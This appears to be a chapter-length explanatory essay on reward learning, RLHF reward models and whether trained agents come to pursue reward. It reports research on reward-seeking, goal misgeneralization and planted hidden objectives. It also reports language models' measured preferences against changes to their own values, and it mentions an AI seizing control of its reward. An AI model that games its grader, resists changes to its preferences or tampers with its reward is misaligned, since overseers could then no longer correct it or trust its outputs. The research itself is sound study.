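r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

If β is 0.13, the robot's reward function gives it about 1.31 for each day on the ladder instead of −1. Picking fruit gives the robot only 1.24 a day, because it has to spend so long on the ground afterwards. The robot therefore stays on the ladder for ever, and Alice's average falls from 1.12 to −1.

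The loss can be much larger. Marklund and colleagues prove that for a given β, the robot always ends up on the ladder if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². With β = 0.1, for example, a 1-in-40 chance of fruit and an M of 1,000 are enough. Alice's average then falls from about 23.8 a day to −1. The robot can also end up on the ladder well outside these limits, as it does in the smaller example.

This can happen because the robot can't return to the rewarding state often and can spend as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only for what comes next. If a fruit were ripe every day, even a reward equal to the ladder's full value wouldn't keep the robot there. Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids the problem by rewarding *changes* in potential, so the robot would gain reward by climbing the ladder and lose it by going back down without the fruit.

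Such mixtures can arise because people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. Someone comparing two short clips of the robot may prefer the one that ends on the ladder because she expects fruit to follow. A method that explains her choice only by what happens within the clips will infer that she likes ladders. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the inferred reward equals the value function plus a constant. In this extreme case (β = 1), with ε = 1/15, the robot stays on the ladder whenever M is above about 1.08.

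Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which fits the explanation, though nobody measured β.

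Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then gradually lengthens the time. A therapist program that valued these early steps for their own sake might repeat them for years, because a cured patient would stop coming. The provider could correct this fault, but the program might then value another step in the same way.

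The proofs that the robot stays on the ladder apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases. The definition also assumes a clear line between means and ends. According to Sotala, people come to value some things for their own sake after valuing them for what they led to. If Alice has eaten vegetables for her health for 20 years and now likes them, an assistant that replaced them with healthy ice cream would be making the opposite mistake, treating an end as a means.

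## What do scores fitted to pairwise choices measure?

Someone who compares two short clips of a robot may be judging what she expects to happen next as well as what she sees. Developers of language models also use comparisons, asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better and turning the choices into numerical scores. Researchers have since used much the same method to study what language models themselves prefer. In both cases the scores look like utilities, but what they measure depends on how the people or models chose.

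### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a score uᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

This is the same logistic rule that described the courier's choice of route. If two options have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. We fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

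The model's predictions can be wrong. Suppose readers choose poem A over poem B three times out of four, and B over C two times out of three. Those are odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. Under the model the odds multiply, so readers should choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they actually choose A over C half the time, no three scores fit all the choices.

Like a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but its unit comes from how consistently someone chooses rather than from the gambles she would accept. Suppose she always takes £10 over £5 and £1,000 over £5. Both fitted differences are then as large as the fitting procedure allows, though she cares far more about the second choice. The scores measure strength of preference only if people choose more consistently when they care more, by exactly the amount the logistic curve requires.

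### From comparisons to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train language models:

1. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a worker picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
3. The original language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

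In the second step, training reduces the quantity

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the worker's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

Up to this point, the procedure is an estimate of a utility function, made by an observer from other people's choices. In the third step the same number becomes a reward signal, which the training algorithm receives after each complete answer. (Whether the trained model comes to pursue that reward is a separate question.)

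*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the two halves of this procedure to different traditions. The idea of weighing outcomes by their value and probability goes back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, and was later taken up by Bentham, Ramsey and von Neumann. "Reward" comes from experiments on animal learning, and the methods for maximising it come from control theory, where engineers usually know what success is, such as using the least energy. Human preferences are less definite. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no correct answer.

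Each step of RLHF therefore brings its own assumptions, most of which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick list:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Ask workers to choose between two answers | Their choices reveal stable preferences, which don't depend on the display or shift after many comparisons |
| Record only which answer they chose | How much better it was doesn't matter |
| Fit one reward model to many workers | Different people's preferences fit on a single scale |
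| Train a language model to raise the score | A higher score means a better answer, even for answers unlike the ones people compared |

The third assumption hides disagreement between people. Suppose workers choose a blunt answer over a tactful one 60% of the time. The blunt answer then scores ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher, whether each worker chooses it 60% of the time or 60% of workers always want bluntness and 40% always want tact. Training on that score would matter little to the first group, but it would regularly give 40% of the second group an answer they reject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't help, because it gives a utility function only to a single consistent agent. According to Lambert and colleagues, people and reward models agree on only about 60 to 75% of comparisons, which leaves room for a lot of disagreement between people.

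Lambert and colleagues use the name "reward model" because it describes the scores' use as a training target without implying that the scores accurately represent human values.

### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

In robotics and games, people often compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Most methods assume that a segment's score is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare segments by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If actions have certain results, then

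regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the highest return available from a state.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. One clip shows the robot stepping towards the goal, and the other shows it stepping away. The best return from the start is −5.

| | Reward in the clip | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
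| Step towards the goal | −1 | −4 | −5 − (−1 − 4) = 0 |
| Step away from the goal | −1 | −6 | −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2 |

The summed rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. With regrets of 0 and 2, the regret model predicts that they will choose the step towards the goal 88% of the time, which is surely closer to what most people would do.

To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Since the participants had learned these amounts, the researchers knew the reward function and could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every segment. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

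The average prediction error, measured by the same logarithmic formula as before, was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Always predicting 50% would give 0.69. These errors correspond to a typical probability of 54% for summed reward and 57% for regret that each model assigned to the choice a person made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. When Knox and colleagues compared pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which is clearer evidence for the regret model.

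The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour and, in a game of chance, that they judge decisions and ignore luck. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one has even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The safe action is better on average if the win is 9, and the risky one is better if the win is 11. Someone who always chooses the clip with the higher reward will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so her choices can't show which action is better.

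Knox and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes gives only an ordinal utility, while judging the decision to take the risky action requires comparing gambles. If people do choose inconsistently, we could also use how often they pick each option to infer whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but that inference depends on the logistic curve being right.

How people compare segments also depends on how their choices are collected. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, varied this while keeping the reward function the same. Displaying each segment's summed reward made people's choices fit the summed-reward model better than a control group's did, and displaying regret made them fit the regret model better. Training people to use one of the two measures also made their choices fit the matching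 model better, but training in regret didn't carry over to a second game with a different reward function, possibly because the participants were tired. The same rewards can therefore produce different choices, and different fitted scores.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Suppose people compare by regret, but the software assumes they compare summed rewards. They choose the step towards the goal 88% of the time, so to fit their choices the software has to give that step a reward 2 higher than the step away. For example, it could assign rewards of 0 and −2, although the true reward for each step is −1.

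Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, identify what the software has learned as the optimal advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The optimal advantage of an action is the change in return from taking it once and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally throughout. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

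If the software learns the advantage function exactly, mistaking it for the reward does little harm. The scores then equal the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with V as each state's potential, so the best policy stays the same. They also make learning easier, because the agent no longer has to look ahead. The robot that picks fruit for Alice wouldn't get stuck on the ladder, since staying there when it could pick fruit has a negative advantage.

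In practice the software learns only an approximation, and comparisons between segments of equal length leave undetermined any constant added to the reward for every step. Rewards of 2 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step back fit the choices exactly as well as rewards of 0 and −2. But with 2 and 0, the robot can step back and forth forever, gaining 2 on each round trip, and never reach the goal. With 0 and −2, it loses 2 on each round trip, so it goes to the goal.

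Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared an agent that planned with the learned scores as rewards to one that simply took the action with the highest score, a choice that adding a constant can't change. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better agent from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. One remedy they found is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This brings the highest score in each state closer to 0 but doesn't completely remove the bias.

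The mistake also matters if the environment changes. If the goal moves to the other side of the robot, the learned scores still favour the old direction, just as the inferred rewards still favour taking the eastbound train.

Knox and colleagues suggest reading the reward models behind chatbots in the same way. Workers compare single responses, and the training treats each response as a complete task, although a conversation may have many turns. That amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, a choice that Knox and colleagues say developers haven't explained. But if workers judge a response partly by how it affects the rest of the conversation, they might prefer a clarifying question that contains no useful information, because the next answer will be better. The score is then an advantage, and choosing the response with the highest score makes sense even in a long conversation. The code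 is the same whether the score is read as a reward or an advantage. Their experiments used grids, however, so they don't show how the people who rate chatbots compare responses.

### Low error and a bad policy

A reward model that fits the comparisons well can still produce bad behaviour, even if everyone agrees on how to compare answers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch. Here "regret" means how much worse the final policy is than the best one, not how someone judges a segment.

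Suppose ordinary answers to a question are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One strange kind of answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 10. If 1 in 1,000 answers in the data is of this kind, the average error is only 0.01. A language model that maximises the score will still give the strange answer every time.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error does guarantee a good policy. In the example, if every kind of answer made up at least 1 in 1,000 of the data, an average error below 0.0001 would mean that no kind could be misjudged by more than 0.1. The answer with the highest score could then be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. But they also prove that for any fixed average error, however small, some realistic datasets allow a mismatch. The rarer an answer is, the less its score affects the average error. The most common test of a reward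 model, according to Lambert and colleagues, uses comparisons that developers held back from training. This test can miss errors in the scores of rare answers for the same reason.

Developers commonly limit the damage by penalising the language model for departing from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gave the strange answer 1 time in 1,000. Its share rises to about 8% with β = 2 and to about 89% with β = 1. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist with penalties of this kind.

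### Asking language models to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers into a percentage for each pair.

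Instead of Bradley–Terry scores, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The main difference from a logistic model is that some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1, a model picks the one with the higher average 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5, and 69% of the time when both are 2.

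Mazeika and colleagues checked in several ways whether the choices behaved like those of an agent with a utility function, and found that more capable models generally came closer:

- They chose more decisively, and more consistently across different wordings.
- They had fewer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.
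- The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.
- The utility they gave to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability.
- When they answered an open question, such as which painting to save from a fire, they more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so over 60% of the time.

The lottery test is especially informative because the unit of these utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses. If a lottery's utility matches the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability, the scale also works for gambles, as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must.

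In the paper, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Its choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that led Alice to the donut shop. More capable models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed substantially.

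The rate of 10 to 1 isn't an answer that the model gave to a direct question. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N lives, and then worked out what numbers of lives would have equal utility. If two countries have the same a, a difference of 2.3a between their values of b gives a rate of 10 to 1. A difference of 1.6a gives 5 to 1, and 3a gives 20 to 1. The exact rate is therefore sensitive to small errors in the fit, though its direction is less so.

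### Do the choices hold up?

Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results stops a model's bias towards answering "A" from favouring one outcome. But a model that always answers "A" will then appear to choose each outcome 50% of the time, just like a model that compares the two outcomes and finds them equally good. To tell these models apart, we have to look at the results for each order separately.

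*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option at 10 time horizons, varying the options' labels and order. At some horizons, most models gave nearly the same answers whether the labels were "a" and "b" or "x" and "y". But in a range of horizons that the paper calls the "reasoning zone", changing the labels had more effect in several model families, and the effect of order was strongest in most families. Across eight scenarios, some models' share of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

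A single utility function may also be the wrong summary even if the answers are stable. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports cycles across models and subjects, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no single ranking can explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

To see how consistent rankings can produce a cycle, suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

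- Parrot, cat, dog
- Cat, dog, parrot
- Dog, parrot, cat

The model then chooses the parrot over the cat, the cat over the dog, and the dog over the parrot, each two times out of three. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. An observer would conclude that the model is indifferent, although it has a definite favourite every time it answers. This result is hard to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles are rare in the largest models, unless the results differ because the papers tested different models and outcomes.

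Another test is whether the fitted utilities predict what models do outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement with seven models. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so by that standard the preferences were coherent. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

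| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task, or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' own rankings had little or no effect on quality. The other results show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell the difference. The results for harmful outcomes show that a sponsor's plans can affect quality, though this may come from training to avoid helping with harm rather than a general tendency to work harder for preferred outcomes.

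The measured preferences may still influence behaviour. A surgeon may care more about one patient than another and operate on both equally well, but her preference could decide which one she would rescue from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman cite a similar finding in language models by Slama and colleagues (2026). The models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted utility is therefore better evidence about choices like the ones in the questionnaire than about how hard a model will work. This also matters for Mazeika and colleagues' proposed remedy of retraining a model so that its utilities match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The retraining reduced political bias in new scenarios, but changing the utilities might not change everything else the model does.

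### Should we measure preferences at all?

These tests assume that a utility function is the right kind of thing to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this for people, arguing that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that a preference leaves out the reasons. Suppose two workers both choose the gentler of two answers, one because it is kind and the other because she thinks it is more accurate. They will disagree about an answer that is gentle but inaccurate.

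The paper also argues that some values have no common measure, so a person may be unable to rank two options even though she doesn't regard them as equally good. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent this. Suppose someone chooses a career in medicine over one in music half the time, and chooses a medical career with a slightly higher salary over the original medical career 99% of the time. The model gives medicine and music equal scores, so it predicts that she will choose the better-paid medical career over music 99% of the time. If she still chooses each of them half the time, no set of scores fits her choices.

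*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore recommends limiting reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. A general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

A defender of RLHF could reply that comparisons don't have to express preferences. Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 (quoted by Lambert and colleagues) that learning a reward from feedback is neutral between ethical views if there is enough feedback. Developers already give workers detailed instructions on what to prioritise, and could ask them which answer a good assistant would give. The scores would then measure how well an answer meets that standard, whatever the worker herself would like. If people can rank answers by that standard, a single number may be a useful summary even though it leaves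 out their reasons.

This reply answers much of the objection to using preferences as the target, but more feedback doesn't solve the problem of values with no common measure. Workers might be just as torn between honesty and kindness when they judge what a good assistant would do. The paper suggests representing such cases with several numbers, or with a range, instead of a single utility. Someone would still have to decide which answer the assistant should give when neither is better.

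## Does an AI system trained on a reward come to want it?

When developers train a language model on scores fitted to people's choices between answers, the model learns to write answers that score highly. It might do this because it wants high scores, or because it wants something that usually goes with them, such as helping the user. It might also want nothing and have picked up habits that score well. All three explanations can fit everything the model does during training.

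### How reward gets into a policy

Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* starts from the difference between being optimised and optimising. A bottle cap has no goals, however long engineers spend optimising it. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans do pursue goals, but replication isn't usually one of them. Mikulik points out that far more people would donate sperm or eggs if it were.

His main example is an agent that learns to solve mazes. It gets a reward for reaching the exit, which in training is always a red door. The designers then stop the training and put the agent in new mazes, where the exits are blue doors and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exit, or it might just walk into walls. But it might also navigate skilfully to a red object in every maze. Its goal would then seem to be reaching red things, although its reward was for reaching doors.

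Mikulik explains this by when the reward is used. The agent chooses each action without consulting the reward, and the training algorithm uses the reward afterwards to change the policy. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of this kind, changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | s)

Here r is the reward or return that followed action a in state s, α sets the step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the probability of that action. A positive reward makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

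Suppose the maze agent's policy notices only whether an object is red and whether it is a door. Each feature has a weight, and the agent heads for a red door with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(w_red + w_door))

After each rewarded approach, the update raises both weights by α(1 − P), because every exit in training is a red door. Once the weights add up to 5, the agent heads for the exit 99% of the time. In the new mazes, a red object and a blue door each score 2.5, so under the softmax rule the agent is equally likely to choose either.

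Now suppose the network detects colour more easily than shape, so that redness registers twice as strongly. The weight for redness then grows twice as fast, and each unit of it adds twice as much to the score. When a red door scores 5, a red object that isn't a door scores 4 and a blue door scores 1, so the agent chooses the red object over the blue door 95% of the time. The reward function is the same in both cases, and it appears only in the update, not in the formula the policy uses to choose.

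Mikulik concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because an agent can't pursue something it has no direct access to. But someone who sends a parcel abroad can want it to arrive even if she'll never find out whether it did. Similarly, a policy could contain a representation of reward, as Mikulik allows, and aim at reward without ever receiving the signal. This seems especially possible for a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning. Mikulik's argument shows only that reward doesn't automatically become the policy's goal.

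### Turner's two claims

Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, claiming that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, won't produce agents that primarily value their reward signal for its own sake. Turner also claims that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function, because reward strengthens some of the agent's ways of thinking and acting rather than giving the agent a measure of how good an outcome is.

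Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task were to get a pizza, such an agent would give up the pizza for the reward signal.

Training on a reward might not produce an agent that wants the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot is mostly processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens that processing. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates. But if it pressed the button, it would be trained to press buttons and would put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much like Everitt and colleagues' agents that judge the future by their present reward function.

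The argument depends on what the agent is thinking about when the reward arrives. Turner accepts that eating pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may strengthen that thought and make you care more about reward. He expects intelligent agents to come to value reward, but only as a secondary value. He sees no more reason for an agent to become preoccupied with reward early on than for a robot that works in a blue room to become preoccupied with blue walls.

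One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the exit is the only rewarded place and the only red thing, agents that seek reward, exits or red things all do equally well.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest return, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. If the guarantee applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

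Potential shaping illustrates his other claim. The shaped rewards for living on the coast gave 10 for arriving and nothing for staying. That would be a strange description of what someone wants, but it works for training an agent to move to the coast and stay there. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and ask what an agent will learn from each reward. Chris van Merwijk, who worked with Mikulik on the original ideas, replied in the comments on Turner's essay that whether to call reward an "objective" is a matter of terminology. He argued that once we know reward works by reinforcing what is already there, we learn nothing more about how the system works by denying that reward is an objective.

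In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. PPO is the more elaborate of the two, and developers often use it for language models. Model-free methods don't use a model of the environment to predict the results of actions.

### When reward does affect the choice

That restriction leaves out systems that plan. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those with the best predicted results, so an estimate of future reward guides its choices. But its plans contain only moves on the board, so it can't consider tampering with the score.

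Even a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that uses rewards to choose. Suppose a network repeatedly picks one of two levers. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but occasionally they swap. If the network has no inputs, it learns to prefer whichever lever has been giving the reward, and it can't respond to a swap once training stops. But if it has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, training can teach it to change levers after a 0, and it will keep doing so after its parameters are fixed. Mikulik's claim that the policy doesn't use the reward is false for this network, though the network may be using rewards only as evidence about which lever is better.

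Paul Christiano made a more general objection in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will usually get it more reward than trying to do the task, so training should favour choosing actions that way. He thought an agent would learn to value the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition.

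Suppose a grader wrongly rejects the proper solution to 10 tasks out of 1,000 and accepts some other answer to each. A policy that always does the task properly gets 990 rewards, and one that wants reward and works out what the grader will accept gets 1,000. Training therefore slightly favours the second policy. But a policy that does the task properly and has memorised the 10 exceptions also gets 1,000, so the grader's mistakes don't make training favour wanting reward over memorising the exceptions.

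Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano that an agent's first few successes might lead it to want to complete the task, and that it might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task completion differed only in extreme cases, such as when an AI has seized control of its reward. It is less plausible if the two differ slightly in almost every case. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which answer the rater will like most.

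Developers also select for high reward. They keep the algorithms and settings that score best, so if reward-seeking policies score better, the methods that produce them may spread. Developers can use a reward model after training too, by having a language model write many answers and returning the one with the highest score. If 1 in 1,000 answers is strange and the reward model wrongly scores such answers above all ordinary ones, a system that picks the best of 1,000 will return a strange answer about 63% of the time. The whole system then optimises the score, even if the language model inside it does not aim for high scores.

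### Agents that learned a different goal

Researchers can test some of these ideas by training an agent on a known reward and seeing what it pursues in a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

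Success rates can hide this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training helped a lot in the coin experiments, but less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level found coins anywhere in the test levels. A maze agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite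 a large area.

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Mikulik's maze with red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape. In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent treated the keys as an end rather than a means, like the robot that stayed on Alice's ladder. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

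Even for a single agent, there may be more than one answer to what it has learned to pursue. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to places beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, moving away from the place the critic rated highest. If we had inferred the agent's goal from the critic, we would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

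Langosco and colleagues used a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to tell a mistaken goal from incompetence. They compared how probable an agent's path was if it was aiming for some square on a grid with how probable the path was if the agent was following an arbitrary rule. An agent that reliably went to the old location of the goal had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

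These experiments confirm that an agent trained on the right reward can learn the wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about whether the agents wanted reward. An agent that wanted reward and firmly believed it came from the end of the level would also run to the right. But if it had any doubt about this, it would have had little to lose by picking up coins on the way, so the fact that the agents ignored the coins is some evidence that they didn't want reward.

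### Working back from a language model's answers

Mikulik suggested using IRL to find out what trained systems pursue. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using the negative of a classifier's toxicity score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

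Their method compares answers to the same prompt from before and after the training. It fits a function R that gives the later, non-toxic answer o⁺ a higher score than the earlier, toxic one o⁻. With x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), the quantity to reduce is

- −x, if x is positive
- −2x, if x is negative

The penalty for putting a pair in the wrong order is therefore twice the gain for putting it in the right order. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

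Those figures were slightly better than the accuracy of the reward used in training. An exact copy of that reward would have matched its accuracy, so the method had found something related to the training reward but different from it. The researchers also directed the algorithm toward toxicity by choosing pairs in which one answer was toxic and the other wasn't. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned can't choose pairs that way.

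*IR³* (2026) needs no such labels. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by e^R and rescaled the results, so that the reward is

R(x, τ) = log [π_E(τ | x)/π₀(τ | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here π₀ is the original model, π_E is the trained one, x is the prompt and τ is the answer. Suppose the original model apologises in 10% of its answers to a prompt and the trained one in 40%. The odds of an apology have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the reward for an answer with an apology is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 higher than for one without. In practice the method trains a network to tell the trained model's answer apart from several by the original model, and uses the network's scores as the reward.

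*IR³* acknowledges that, as with other kinds of IRL, the reward function it recovers isn't unique. Even a unique one wouldn't show whether the model wants reward. A model that apologises because it wants to be polite and one that apologises because it expects a higher score would give the same responses, so the method would assign them the same reward function. That function describes how training changed the model's behaviour.

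### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change models' beliefs to distinguish those that seek reward from those that want to help users. If a model comes to believe that the grader, the automated process that scores its output, now scores different things highly but users' preferences haven't changed, a reward-seeking model should follow the grader, and a model that wants to help users should not.

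The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For example, in the documents used to train one copy of a model, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer explicit loops. Another copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI systems behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate a described behavior. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used comprehensions than the second.

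The documents had to describe both the grader's and the users' tastes. In an earlier version, they covered one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. A model that cared only about users might likewise copy the grader's style because it assumed that users liked the same style.

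Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards is less reliable, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks and colleagues had used invented documents in a closely related way in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and found that the models acted on them. A test that uses invented documents should also give the right answer when researchers already know what a model pursues, so Højmark and colleagues planted objectives in three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. One copy learned to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership.

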